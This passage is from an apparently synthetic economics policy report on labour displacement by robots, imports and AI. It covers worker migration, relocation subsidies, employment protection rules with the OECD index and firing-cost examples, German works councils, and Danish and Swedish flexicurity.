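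One more robot per 1,000 workers cut population growth by 0.78 percentage points a decade but the ten-year arrival rate by only 0.28 points, so the drop in arrivals leaves nearly two thirds of the slowdown unexplained. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the migration estimates use tax records and start in 2000, while the population estimates start in 1990.

Chinese imports reduced factory employment more than robots did, but left the population unchanged. Faber and colleagues attribute this contrast to effects outside manufacturing. Robots also reduced employment in shops, construction and business services, apparently in part because displaced workers had less to spend. Imports had no such effect, and in zones that already specialised in services they increased service employment and attracted newcomers. Cheaper imported parts may have allowed firms to expand their service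 work. In the researchers' model, a plausible difference in how much robots and imports cut firms' costs is enough to produce the whole contrast.

Robots eliminated service jobs or prevented firms from creating them, and many of those jobs would have gone to people with at least some college education, who move more readily. When robots reduced this group's employment by 1%, its population fell by 0.60%. The same percentage fall in employment among people without any college education reduced their population by 0.27%. Robots slowed population growth only in zones whose neighbours had many college-educated residents, some of whom would otherwise have moved in.

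A fall in population is poor evidence that displaced workers have found jobs elsewhere, because it can happen when fewer people move in. For example, a zone that loses 1,000 welding jobs might also attract 1,000 fewer accountants and sales managers, which would lower its population without reducing the number of unemployed welders. Employment and wages in zones exposed to robots also stayed low for a long time despite the change in migration.

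The result for imports is less settled. Greenland and others found in 2019 that Chinese competition did change local populations. Faber and colleagues say their result differs because they adjusted more strictly for other influences on migration.

### Following people as well as places

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019, using payroll records from 43 states linked to census and tax data. It compared zones that faced more Chinese competition with zones that faced less.

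By 2019, a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4% of its original working-age population, or about one manufacturing job in seven. Other industries had added jobs equal to 3.5% of that population. The net gain came entirely after 2010. But the share of working-age residents with a job was about 1 percentage point lower than in a zone with average exposure, because the population had grown faster than employment. The estimate of this gap is imprecise, and the true gap could have been zero by 2019.

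The table shows where the net gain came from in a zone that began with 100,000 working-age people. Each figure is the difference from a zone with average exposure.

| Source of the change in employment, 2000–2019 | Jobs |
|---|---|
| People who were under 18 in 2000 | +1,680 |
| Adults with no recorded job in 2000 who later found one | +1,040 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +290 |
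| Fewer workers arriving from jobs in other zones | −580 |
| More workers leaving employment | −420 |
| Workers passing the age of 64, and rounding | +100 |
| Total | +2,110 |

On average, people who already worked in an exposed zone became less likely to take a job elsewhere, the opposite of what the older view predicts. White workers moved out less often, but Black, Hispanic and other non-white workers, taken together, moved out more often.

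Many of the adults with no recorded job in 2000 were immigrants who found their first American job in an exposed zone. Others may have moved from elsewhere in the United States, but the records do not show where people lived before they had a job. Internal migration could therefore account for more of the recovery than the table shows.

Foreign competition pushed some factory workers into other local industries, but they filled few of the new jobs there. Net moves from manufacturing to other local industries equalled only 14% of the factory jobs lost and 6% of the jobs gained in those industries. Autor and colleagues also found that, among everyone who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, the share who had moved to another local industry was 2.5 percentage points higher in a zone with one standard deviation more exposure to foreign competition, and the share working in a different zone was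 1.6 points lower.

The employment rate of these former factory workers fell by about 1 percentage point by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019, though often through jobs in lower-paying industries. Most of the local job growth was in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and 62% of the net gain was in jobs that would have been in the lowest-paid third in 2000.

Autor and colleagues suggest several reasons why people stayed, but cannot tell from their data which matters most. Displaced workers may lack the money to move or not want to leave family and friends. Public benefits buy more where housing has become cheaper. The places where a furniture maker would look for work may also have been losing furniture jobs.

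### How AI may differ from a trade shock

Workers displaced by AI could have more trouble finding a better place to move to than workers displaced by imports. Someone who loses a factory job to imports can look for a town whose factories make something else. But if insurers everywhere buy the same software, a claims clerk gains little by moving to another city without also changing occupation.

In some respects, workers exposed to AI may find it easier to move than those exposed to imports or robots. Barreto and colleagues find that highly educated workers, who tend to live in cities, are more exposed than others to new digital technology and less exposed to trade. They cite estimates that the share of workers in jobs exposed to generative AI ranges from about 16% in some regions to more than 70% in others. Because migration among college-educated Americans responds more strongly to local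 job losses, Faber and colleagues think it could spread the effects of AI more evenly across regions than it spread those of imports or robots.

But many exposed workers are not mobile graduates. Some of the clerical and administrative staff in Manning and Aguirre's vulnerable group may find it as hard to move as factory workers did. People who are not exposed to AI could also suffer. If law firms and banks in a city stop recruiting, fewer young graduates will arrive, and restaurants, hairdressers and builders will have fewer customers. That would resemble the effect of robots more than that of Chinese imports.

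### What keeps people where they are

People in OECD countries move from regions with low employment to regions with high employment, but much too slowly to close the gaps, as Königs, Pinto and colleagues find in chapter 2 of the *Employment Outlook 2026*. Regions with weak labour markets are often close together, so a job seeker may have to move a long way to reach a stronger one. A long move can mean losing childcare from grandparents, or forcing a partner to give up a job.

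Housing costs can cancel out most of the gain from moving. A clerk might earn $36,000 at home and $46,000 in a growing city, but pay rent of $1,500 a month there instead of $800. The extra rent would take $8,400 of the $10,000 raise, leaving $1,600 a year before tax. At that rate, it would take more than three years to earn back $5,000 in moving costs.

If job losses push down local house prices, as robots did in exposed commuting zones, homeowners may also be unable to sell for enough to repay their mortgage. Someone who owes $140,000 on a house now worth $135,000 needs another $5,000 to clear the loan, before paying for a home in a more expensive city.

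Social housing tenants risk losing their subsidised rent if they move. The OECD reports that very few countries let people keep their priority for social housing when they move to another area. Someone who gives up a subsidised flat to take a distant job may have to join a new waiting list and pay market rent in the meantime. In the Australian state of Victoria, one of the few exceptions, social housing tenants can apply for a transfer if their employment changes and they need to move far from their home.

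### Paying people to move

Governments can cover some of the cost of moving. Sweden's public employment service explicitly aims to encourage job seekers to move to places with better prospects. Germany has paid moving costs for unemployed people who take a job too far away to commute to. Marco Caliendo, Steffen Künn and Robert Mahlstedt evaluated the German subsidy in *The Return to Labor Market Mobility* (2017).

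People willing to move across the country may be more determined or more employable than those who stay, so simply comparing the two groups would introduce selection bias. The three researchers instead used differences in how readily local employment offices used the subsidy, much as Hyman used differences between lenient and strict investigators. They found that subsidised movers had higher wages and more stable jobs than they would have had without the subsidy, largely because searching over a wider area led them to more suitable jobs.

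This is good evidence that some unemployed people stay where they are even though they would gain from moving, provided that offices keen on the subsidy were not also better at finding people work in other ways. The estimate applies only to job seekers whom the subsidy persuaded to move. We can infer little from it about a 55-year-old with a mortgage and a sick parent, who might refuse a much larger sum.

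Some relocation subsidies go to people who would have moved anyway. If a government pays $2,000 each to 100 movers and 80 of them would have moved without the subsidy, each additional move costs $10,000. That could still cost less than paying someone benefits for a long period. A subsidy also doesn't help people who can pay for the move but cannot find an affordable home or a childcare place in the new region.

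### Bringing jobs to people

On average across OECD countries, the employment rate is 11.4 percentage points higher in the top fifth of regions than in the bottom fifth. The gap is 24.8 points in Italy, 17.4 in Canada, 5.6 in Sweden and 3.2 in Czechia. Gaps tend to be larger where statisticians divide a country into smaller regions, so comparisons between countries are only approximate. Königs and colleagues estimate that differences in residents' age, sex, education and household type account for a third to a half of the gap. Much of the rest probably reflects the jobs available in each region. Regional differences in employment have narrowed in most countries since the early 2010s, but widened in 8 of the 29 with data.

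Migration can make a weak region weaker, because those who leave tend to be younger and better educated. In countries with data, people educated beyond high school are at least 5 percentage points more likely to leave a low-employment region in a given year than people with less schooling. Suppose a region has 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them employed, and 5,000 adults leave, 4,000 of whom had jobs there. If unemployed residents fill the 4,000 vacancies, the employment rate rises from 60% to 63%. If no residents have the right qualifications and employers cut the jobs, it falls to 59%.

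Staying can have lasting consequences. The OECD reports that, over five years, people in the poorest regions are nearly 40% more likely than those in the richest to remain in the lowest-income group. In its press release on the report, the OECD (2026) accepts that many people cannot realistically move and calls for more good jobs where they live, as well as help for those who want to leave. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, gives more weight in its response, *Employment Outlook 2026* (2026), to the risk that migration widens regional divides, and calls for investment in less developed regions.

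Governments can try to attract employers with better transport, digital networks and training, or with support for particular industries. The OECD's examples include Canada, which concentrates public AI investment in regions that already have researchers, skilled workers and related firms. This may produce successful companies but is unlikely to help a town with none of these advantages. The OECD also advises regions to attract several industries, since a town that replaces one dominant employer with another remains just as vulnerable.

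New employers will not necessarily hire the people who lost their jobs, as the recovery in areas exposed to Chinese competition showed. Autor and colleagues expect support for these areas to benefit young people and immigrants as well as long-term residents.

To give displaced workers a better chance, the OECD recommends forecasting which skills local employers will need and choosing courses to match. A Dutch research centre helps officials do this. A former machinist could then train for a job at a nearby hospital that is about to expand. It is still uncertain whether attracting employers helps displaced workers much. Autor and colleagues point out that researchers have done little to test whether regional policies reduce the harm from foreign competition.

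## Employment protection rules

Employment protection legislation (EPL) sets the rules on dismissal, notice, severance pay and temporary contracts. It applies when employers are deciding whom to dismiss and hire, which is earlier than retraining and moving, which help workers an employer no longer wants. EPL can prevent a job loss, delay it, or make the employer pay part of its cost. It can also make employers reluctant to hire, which harms people already out of work.

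### What the rules require

A notice period is the time between the announcement of a dismissal and the worker's departure, during which the employer must keep paying the worker. Severance pay is a sum the worker receives on leaving. *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026), chapter 6 of the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026*, describes the rules in 36 member countries as of January 2025. On average, notice periods and severance pay both increase with length of service, but severance pay increases much faster.

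| Time in the job | Notice, months | Severance, months of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 years | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 years | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The averages cover countries with very different laws. After four years in a job, a dismissed worker is entitled to nothing in the United States and to six months' pay in Türkiye. A month of notice costs a firm less than a month of severance pay, because the worker can still do some work during the notice period. Notice also lets the worker look for another job before becoming unemployed.

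Most countries also require a valid reason for dismissal. An insurer that has automated its claims department has an economic reason, but countries differ in how closely judges may examine it. In some, judges can reject only false or plainly irrational reasons, while in others they can ask whether the firm needed to cut the post. The law may also require the firm to consider a transfer or retraining first. A firm that loses in court may have to pay compensation or take the worker back, so even a firm with a good case has to allow for the chance of losing.

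Before any dismissal, employers in Austria need approval from the works council, which employees elect, and employers in the Netherlands need approval from the public employment service or a court. Getting approval takes time but makes a later lawsuit less likely. Almost all OECD countries require employers to consult a third party or get its permission before a mass dismissal. On average, a firm must wait 30 days before it can give notice of a mass dismissal, compared with 9 days when it dismisses one person for economic reasons.

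Employers could avoid all these rules by hiring people on fixed-term contracts, which usually expire without payment. About half of OECD countries therefore allow such contracts only for certain kinds of work, such as seasonal jobs. About three quarters limit their total length, to an average of 41 months. But ten countries set no limit on the number of consecutive contracts, so an employer there can hire someone for a month at a time and end the job at almost any point.

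### How a firing cost changes dismissals and hiring

Suppose that F is everything a firm pays to dismiss a worker, and L is the loss it expects if it keeps the worker after the job has become unprofitable. The firm dismisses the worker only if L is greater than F. Before hiring, it also considers the chance p that the job will become unprofitable. If G is its profit when all goes well, it hires only if

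(1 − p)G − p × min(L, F) > 0

The term min(L, F) is the smaller of the two amounts, because the firm will choose the cheaper option. The table applies this to an insurer considering hiring a claims clerk, using invented figures. The insurer would make $12,000 from the clerk if all went well, and would lose $30,000 by keeping the clerk after software had taken over the work.

| Firing cost | What the insurer does if software takes over | Expected profit from hiring, 20% risk | Expected profit from hiring, 40% risk |
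|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Dismisses the clerk | $9,600 | $7,200 |
| $20,000 | Dismisses the clerk | $5,600 | −$800 |
| $40,000 | Keeps the clerk | $3,600 | −$4,800 |

The middle row is the worst for the clerk's job security because the firing cost is too low to save the job but high enough to discourage hiring. At a 40% risk, either firing cost stops the insurer from hiring. By this logic, employment protection discourages permanent hiring most in the occupations that employers expect to automate.

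In the model, employment protection can either raise or lower total employment, because firms dismiss fewer people but also hire fewer. Wiese, Jalles and de Haan (2025), who study reforms that tightened the rules in 25 OECD countries, also describe the effect as ambiguous in theory.

So far the calculation includes only the firm's money. Suppose a dismissal also costs the clerk $25,000 in lost earnings and the government $10,000 in benefits and lost tax. Without a firing cost, the insurer would dismiss the clerk to avoid a loss of $5,000, and the three together would be $30,000 worse off. A firing cost of $35,000 would prevent that, and the insurer would still dismiss the clerk if the job was losing more than $35,000. With a firing cost of $100,000, the insurer would keep the clerk in a job that was losing $90,000, when the clerk could have done more useful work elsewhere.

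Supporters of protection say that it makes firms bear costs they would otherwise pass on to workers and the public, and critics say that it keeps people in jobs that should disappear. In this example, both are right at different levels of F, and Georgieff takes much the same view. It is hard to know whether a country is above or below the best level. Cahuc and Palladino (2024), in *Employment Protection Legislation and Job Reallocation Across Sectors, Firms and Workers*, review the evidence and conclude that the rules significantly affect productivity, innovation and growth, but that researchers still struggle to measure by how much.

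### Lazear's argument that severance pay can be neutral

The economist Edward Lazear pointed out in *Job Security Provisions and Employment* (1990) that a firm and a worker can cancel out the effect of a severance law by changing the timing of pay. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 a year and the government introduces severance pay of $20,000 for anyone dismissed after a year. The employer could respond by paying new clerks $20,000 less in the first year and $20,000 more in the second.

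| | Without the law | With the law and adjusted pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in year 1 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Pay in year 2, if the clerk stays | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Severance, if the clerk leaves after year 1 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total for a clerk who stays | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total for a clerk dismissed after year 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The insurer now owes the clerk the extra $20,000 in year 2, as severance if it dismisses the clerk and as higher pay if it doesn't. Dismissal therefore still saves it $50,000, so it hires and dismisses the same people as before. The clerk is no better protected, having paid for the severance in advance.

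This works only under strict conditions. The worker must receive the full firing cost, but legal fees and the cost of delays go to other people or to nobody. Starting pay must be free to fall, which a minimum wage or collective agreement may prevent. The clerk must be able to live on $30,000 for a year, or borrow, and must trust the insurer to stay in business and keep its promise. The argument also applies only to new contracts. Someone hired before the law changed has already received the higher starting pay, so the new severance right benefits that worker at the firm's expense.

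Few labour markets meet all these conditions, so severance laws probably affect hiring and dismissal, though less where pay can partly adjust. Lazear's argument also explains why severance pay is a poor way to charge firms for what dismissals cost the public. A tax is harder to offset through pay because the money goes to the government, not the worker. Since September 2022, France has charged firms in some sectors higher unemployment insurance contributions if more of their workers leave than is average for the sector.

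### The OECD index

The OECD has scored the strictness of countries' rules since the early 1990s, on a scale from 0 (least strict) to 6 (most strict). Its current method, version 4, gives equal weight to four aspects of dismissing one permanent employee.

| Aspect (25% each) | Items | Weight of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Notification; delay before notice can begin | 1/8 |
| Notice and severance | Notice after 9 months, 4 years and 20 years | 1/28 |
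| | Severance after 9 months, 4 years and 20 years | 1/21 |
| Unfair dismissal rules | Definition; probationary period; compensation; reinstatement | 1/16 |
| Enforcement | Time limit for claims; burden of proof; advance approval; unemployment benefits after an agreed departure | 1/16 |

A separate score covers collective dismissals, averaging the scores for rules on dismissing 10, 45 and 120 workers within a month. The overall score for permanent contracts weights individual dismissals at 5/7 and collective ones at 2/7. A country with 2.0 for individual dismissals and 3.4 for collective ones would score 2.4 overall.

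Temporary contracts have their own index. In version 3, it covered only the rules on hiring, with half the weight on fixed-term contracts and half on agency workers. Version 4 reduces each of these weights to a third and gives the remaining third to the cost of ending a fixed-term contract. Version 4 also adds enforcement to the index for permanent contracts, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The version 4 series begins in 2013, so studies of earlier reforms have to use older versions.

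The table shows where some countries stood in 2025.

| Countries | Dismissing permanent staff | Ending a fixed-term contract |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Ireland | Less strict half of the OECD | Possible at any time at almost no cost |
| Latvia, Mexico | Relatively strict | Possible at any time at almost no cost |
| France, Netherlands, Spain | Stricter half | Firms usually have to wait for the end date and pay severance |
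| Portugal | Stricter half | The strictest rules in the OECD |

Georgieff warns against reading much into small differences, because the scores turn mostly qualitative information into numbers. The total score can also hide large changes. In 2020 the Netherlands gave severance rights to workers with less than two years' service and reduced them for some with more than ten years. The two changes cancelled out, so the country's score stayed the same.

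#### What the index leaves out

The index covers court rulings and collective agreements that apply to a whole country or industry, but not agreements at a single firm. It also leaves out the public sector and small firms, such as a shop with ten employees. Where rules depend on firm size, it uses the average for firms with 35, 150 and 350 employees.

The OECD indicator doesn't measure how easily workers can get to court or how long they wait for a decision. Slow courts may worry employers with years of uncertainty, but they may also discourage workers who can't wait that long. The OECD leaves out court delays partly because of these opposing effects and partly because countries don't publish comparable figures. The enforcement items it does include can produce odd results. The United States has some of the least strict rules overall but scores highly on enforcement, mainly because workers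 with a claim can have years to make it, such as four in California and six in New York. These long deadlines don't help the many workers whose employers can dismiss them without giving a reason.

The index also measures what the law requires, not whether employers obey it. Spain already had fairly strict limits on temporary contracts before 2022, but between 24% and 27% of its employees had one from 2015 to 2021. Temporary workers have little reason to sue an employer who might renew their contract. A displaced worker's protection can therefore be much weaker than the national score indicates.

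### Hiring, dismissal and time out of work

Most studies find that stricter rules reduce dismissals, hiring and voluntary departures, as the firing-cost model predicts. What this does to unemployment is less obvious. If a share s of employed people lose their jobs each month and a share f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

If 2% of employed workers lose their jobs each month and 20% of unemployed workers find one, the unemployment rate is about 9% and unemployment lasts five months on average. If stricter rules halve both shares, half as many people lose their jobs, but they take ten months on average to find another, so the unemployment rate stays at about 9%. An unchanged unemployment rate is therefore not evidence that protection has no effect, and protection may harm the workers who are displaced despite it.

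The country comparison by Bertheau and colleagues does not settle whether this happens in practice. Displaced workers lost the most earnings in Spain, Portugal and Italy, which all have strict dismissal rules. But France also ranks in the stricter half of the OECD, and its displaced workers lost no more than those in Denmark, where the rules are much looser. Austrian workers lost nearly twice as much, although Austria's rules for individual dismissals are fairly loose. This is only a rough check, because the rankings are from 2025 and the earnings records are older, but strictness is not the main reason for the differences.

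The type of protection matters too. Jonas Cederlöf and others found that workers in Sweden with longer notice spent less time without a job and earned more in their next one. Job searches were more effective during the notice period than during unemployment. Notice therefore seems to help even workers who lose their jobs, while a rule that only makes lawsuits more likely helps them less clearly.

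Employment protection matters most to older workers, who are more likely to stop working for good after losing a job. In France, the Netherlands and Sweden, more people left their jobs when protection ended at or after pension age, which suggests it had been keeping some of them employed. But extra protection for older workers can make firms less willing to hire them. It may also lead firms to dismiss younger colleagues in their place, as Georgieff and Lepinteur suggest from evidence in France.

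Slower movement between jobs hurts the whole economy. Studies Georgieff cites find that under strict rules, fewer workers move from unproductive firms to productive ones, and productivity within firms grows more slowly. But the gains from looser rules don't necessarily reach workers. TUAC's *Employment protection works* cites an OECD study of Italy's 2015 reform, which made dismissal easier. Productivity at the affected firms rose by an average of 1% a year, while the share of income going to workers fell by up to 0.7%. TUAC represents unions, which have an interest in this argument, but the result comes from OECD researchers.

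### Permanent and temporary workers

A firm that finds permanent staff expensive to dismiss can hire temporary workers instead. Economists call the result dualism, a labour market in which some people have very secure jobs and many others have jobs that employers can end easily. When software reduces the need for clerks, an insurer with both kinds of employee can let the temporary contracts expire. Protecting permanent staff then shifts the risk to temporary workers, who are often younger and may not appear in counts of displaced workers because they had never held an established job.

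The gap in legal protection between permanent and temporary staff only partly explains how much employers use temporary contracts. Latvia has strict rules for permanent staff and very loose ones for ending temporary contracts, but only 2.4% of its employees had a fixed-term contract in 2024, compared with 11% across the OECD. TUAC's *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026) attributes to the OECD and the World Bank the view that strict protection of permanent jobs inevitably leads employers to overuse temporary contracts, and disputes it.

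Governments can narrow the gap by making permanent staff easier to dismiss or temporary staff harder to hire. After the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, many made dismissal easier, but Georgieff finds that this has changed. Between 2019 and 2025, Austria, New Zealand and Portugal substantially tightened their rules on dismissing permanent staff, according to the index, and only Greece substantially loosened them. Australia, Japan, Mexico, Norway and Spain clearly tightened the rules on temporary work, while Italy and the Netherlands relaxed theirs.

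Some of these reforms made the cost of a dismissal more predictable without necessarily lowering it. In 2021, Greece introduced a scale that lets courts award unfairly dismissed workers between three months' wages and twice the normal severance pay instead of reinstating them. A firm can plan for a known cost more easily than for a small chance of a very large one. Workers with strong cases may be worse off, since they can no longer count on getting their jobs back.

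Spain's reform of March 2022, the clearest test of stricter limits on temporary work, abolished a widely used contract for specific projects and shortened training contracts. The share of employees with permanent contracts rose from about 74% at the end of 2021 to 84% in early 2024. Permanent contracts without guaranteed hours, which critics had feared firms would switch to, accounted for less than a fifth of the increase. Studies of Spain and of similar reforms in Italy and Portugal suggest that total employment changed little. The Spanish result is encouraging, but the reform took effect during a recovery from the pandemic, and a recession would test the new permanent jobs more severely.

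### Whether protection speeds or slows automation

The firing-cost model suggests that employment protection slows the automation of jobs that people hold but may speed up the automation of vacant ones. Suppose an insurer can buy software for $60,000 that would save $90,000 in wages by replacing a clerk. If dismissing the clerk costs $40,000, the insurer would lose $10,000 by buying the software, so it waits. When the clerk retires, there is no firing cost and the software brings a gain of $30,000. The insurer then has an extra reason to buy it, because dismissing a new clerk could also be expensive.

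*Labor Services At Will* (Presidente, 2017) finds that stricter protection leads to more investment in industrial robots. The study uses robot shipments to 18 sectors in 14 countries, and compares countries before and after they changed their laws with countries that did not change theirs. Presidente argues that a firm can switch off a robot when demand falls, but must keep paying a worker it can't dismiss. If so, protection should encourage automation most in sectors with large swings in demand, and the study finds this pattern. This makes the result more convincing, because a general change in a country's economic policy would not obviously affect volatile sectors more than stable ones.

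By contrast, Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2021), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, report that countries with stronger legal protection have adopted fewer robots. They attribute this to firing costs, which make it more expensive to adjust the workforce and so make investing in robots riskier. They also see signs that protection encourages robot adoption in industries that rely heavily on capital, where firms may buy robots to reduce workers' power to demand a larger share of the profit once the firm has paid for its equipment. Presidente's use of changes in the law is a better guide to cause and effect than a comparison between countries, which may differ in many other ways. But protection could encourage robots in some industries and discourage them in others, and neither study covers AI.

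Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, studied what kind of technology firms introduce, using survey data on manufacturing firms in 18 European countries from 2000 to 2016. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden greatly relaxed their rules on temporary workers during this period, which the study defines as a fall of more than 20% in the OECD index. Manera and Uccioli compared these five with the other countries before and after the reforms.

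After the reforms, the share of innovating firms that introduced new products rose by 10 percentage points, a 15% increase. The share that changed only their production processes fell by 10 points, a 35% decrease. The total number of innovating firms hardly changed. In the study's model, firms that can freely adjust their temporary workforce gain more from new products, whose sales are uncertain, while other firms gain more from making their permanent staff more productive.

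Firms that wanted to cut labour costs were more likely to change their processes, so the result suggests that strict rules on temporary work encourage labour-saving technology. But a new production process can also be something other than automation, such as a better way of delivering goods. The study also has only five countries with a large reform, and their laws on permanent staff hardly changed, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a government made permanent employees easier to dismiss.

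These results are hard to apply to AI, partly because strict employment protection seems to affect computers and robots differently. Presidente cites research by Eric Bartelsman and others showing that sectors which rely heavily on information technology are smaller and grow more slowly under strict protection, and attributes the difference to official statistics counting robots as machinery. AI is more like information technology in this respect. But robots are attractive in Presidente's model because firms can easily switch them off, and a firm that rents AI software by the month can cancel it even more easily.

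The same disagreement extends to why Europe invests less in AI than the United States. The OECD's *Economic Outlook* of December 2025 named strict employment protection as a possible reason. TUAC replies that other OECD work points to capital markets and public investment instead. The available studies cannot settle this, because they cover other technologies and mostly end before firms began buying current AI systems.

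### Whether firms retrain their own staff

Dismissal costs can make retraining a worker cheaper than replacing them. Suppose an insurer no longer needs a claims clerk but does need a fraud investigator. Retraining the clerk costs $15,000, and recruiting an investigator costs $5,000. If dismissal is free, the insurer recruits, but if dismissal costs $20,000, replacing the clerk costs $25,000 in total, so the insurer retrains. Workers who expect to keep their jobs also have more reason to learn skills that only their employer values.

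The best evidence that this happens during automation comes from German works councils. They can veto a dismissal, and only a labour court can overrule them. They can also influence which pay group the firm places a worker in. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied plants that installed robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018. They linked a plant survey to employment records, so they could follow workers who left.

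The study matched each worker at a plant that installed robots with a similar worker in the same industry and occupation at a plant that did not. Either both plants had a works council or neither did. This gave separate estimates of the effect of robots on workers at plants with and without a works council. The difference between them is the study's estimate of how much works councils changed that effect.

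Production workers became about 4 percentage points more likely to stay after robots arrived, but only where there was a works council. Older workers benefited most, with an employment rate 2 percentage points higher in later years, while younger workers who left found new jobs easily. Works councils also raised the pay of older workers and of those doing routine manual work by about 3.5%, mainly by preventing cuts.

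Training also increased. Plants with a works council already had about 5 percentage points more of their staff in training than plants without one. The gap grew to about 15 points around the time the robots arrived, then returned to about 5. Plants with works councils bought no fewer robots than other plants, but they chose better ones, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a firm that has to consider the cost of displacing workers will reject machines that would save it only a little money.

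The effect on retention disappeared at plants that had trouble finding staff, because firms retrain workers anyway when hiring is expensive. In the insurer example, if recruiting an investigator costs $20,000 instead of $5,000, the firm will retrain the clerk even when dismissal is free. Protection therefore makes the most difference when labour is plentiful, which is also when dismissed workers have the most trouble finding another job.

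The study's results may partly reflect other differences between plants with and without works councils, such as size. In 2015, 89% of workers at German plants with more than 500 employees had a works council, compared with 9% at plants with 5 to 50. A large carmaker has more vacancies to retrain people for than a small workshop, and may have better managers. Comparing each worker only with people at plants with the same works council status removes lasting differences between the two groups, but large firms may still handle new robots better for reasons unrelated to the works council.

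The German result is also consistent with the finding that strict dismissal laws encourage firms to buy robots. Presidente studies how many robots firms buy when national law changes, while Findeisen and colleagues study what happens to staff after a plant buys its first robots. Works councils and general firing costs could have different effects even though both protect the same workers, because a works council can negotiate over who moves to which job, whereas a firing cost only makes dismissal more expensive.

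Pierre-Jean Messe and Bénédicte Rouland found that stricter protection of older French workers gave firms more reason to train them. Pawel Adrjan and others found that Spanish firms provided more training after the government restricted temporary contracts. But if a firm has no other work for its staff, employment protection gives them only notice and severance pay.

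## Combining easier dismissal with income and retraining

Some governments let employers dismiss staff fairly easily but protect workers' income and help them move to new jobs. Denmark has long taken this approach, known as flexicurity, from "flexibility" and "security". Sweden moved in the same direction in 2022. The United States tried a narrower measure, wage insurance, which tops up displaced workers' pay when their new job pays less than their old one.

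### The parts of Danish flexicurity

An agreement that ended a long national lockout in 1899 gave Danish employers a general right to hire and fire, in return for accepting workers' right to organise. *Danish Flexicurity* (Kreiner and Svarer, 2022) compares the modern Danish system with the American one, using figures from about 2019.

| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| OECD employment protection score (0 to 6) | 1.8 | 1.3 |
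| Longest period of unemployment insurance | 24 months | 6 months |
| Share of former net income after 3 months without work | 83% | 57% |
| Share of former net income in the third year | 67% | 8% |
| Spending on benefits, share of GDP | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Spending on active measures, share of GDP | 2.0% | 0.1% |

The income shares are for a single person without children who had earned two thirds of the average wage. Better-paid workers get back a smaller share. By the third year, unemployment insurance has run out in both countries. The Danish figure for that year consists of means-tested help, so a displaced manager with savings or a working partner might get little of it.

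Unemployed Danes have to apply for jobs, accept suitable offers and take part in programmes. They first meet a caseworker within a month. The caseworker can send them on a short job-search or vocational course, or on a four-week work placement. Longer courses and subsidised jobs of up to four months usually come after six months. In 2021 about 12% of unemployed people lost some benefit for breaking the rules. A senior official at the Danish labour agency told KALW (2025), a Californian radio station, that people receive benefits in exchange for looking for work.

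Unions tolerate easy dismissal because benefits are generous. Generous benefits can also weaken the incentive to find work, and compulsory programmes are meant to counteract that. Having to attend a programme is a small burden for someone who wants a job and cannot find one, but it may discourage someone who is content to live on benefits from staying on them.

### How much the Danish package explains

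Denmark already had easy dismissal and generous benefits in the 1980s, but unemployment averaged more than 10% between 1980 and 1994. Benefits lasted two and a half years, and workers who joined a programme at the end qualified for another two and a half. In a survey from the early 1990s, 40% of recipients were not looking for work, not ready to start, or both.

A 1994 reform made programmes compulsory, and later changes cut the benefit period to four years and then to two. The share of unemployed people who take part in a programme each year rose from one in six to more than half. Unemployment averaged 4.4% from 2006 to 2020. Kreiner and Svarer attribute this mainly to the compulsory programmes, along with the shorter benefit period.

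Other explanations are weaker but not negligible. Strong demand was not enough in the boom of the mid-1980s, when unemployment fell only to 8% and hourly pay in industry rose by 7% a year. Short distances probably help Danes change employer without moving house, but Denmark was just as small in 1993, when unemployment reached 14%. Collective bargaining is also much older than the improvement, though it became more flexible in the 1990s as firms and local unions began to settle more of the pay themselves. Kreiner and Svarer consider that change too small to explain the fall in unemployment, but a before-and-after comparison of one country cannot show exactly how much each reform contributed.

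Experiments give firmer evidence about the programmes. In the winter of 2005–06, two Danish counties gave newly unemployed people born on the 1st to the 15th of a month early job-search courses and frequent meetings with caseworkers. Those still unemployed after 18 weeks had to enter a full-time programme. People born later in the month got the usual service. After ten weeks, about 50% of the group given early help were still unemployed, compared with 60% of the other group. The Danish Economic Council estimated that the government made a net gain of about $2,500 per person.

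Researchers found that job-search help and the prospect of having to attend a programme were the parts of the experiment that had the most effect. Many people found work before their programme began. In a later experiment, individual meetings with caseworkers did more for public finances than starting programmes early. These results support the Danish system of obligations but don't show that its retraining courses work. Leaving unemployment sooner also doesn't mean finding a job that pays as well as the old one. Trials with people who were ill or had been unemployed for a long time had less positive results.

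*The Danish labor market, 2000–2022* (Andersen 2023) argues that flexicurity withstood both the financial crisis and the pandemic. The pandemic was an unusual test, however, because the government paid firms to keep their staff. Displaced workers in France also lose no more than those in Denmark, so flexicurity is not the only way to limit losses.

### Swedish councils and the bargain of 2022

In Sweden, help can begin before a worker becomes unemployed. Employers and unions run job security councils under collective agreements, which employers fund. The council TRR serves salaried staff in private companies, and TSL serves manual workers. Once an employer gives notice, a council adviser can help the worker look for openings or choose a course while the worker is still being paid. That timing fits the finding by Cederlöf and others that job searches go better during notice than afterwards,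 though their study does not show how much the councils' advice adds.

Swedish employers who cut jobs normally have to dismiss the most recently hired people first. In 2022, after a deal between employers' organisations and unions, the government gave employers more freedom to depart from that order. Workers gained the right to apply for transition study support (*omställningsstudiestöd*), which pays people in mid-career to study. They can apply while still employed, and most recipients do.

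Applicants must have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years and at least 12 of the past 24 months. In practice, this rules out anyone under 27. Full support ends in the year a person turns 60, but a shorter grant is available for a few more years. Since July 2025, the eight-year condition has depended only on earnings. The threshold was also lowered, so more part-time workers qualify.

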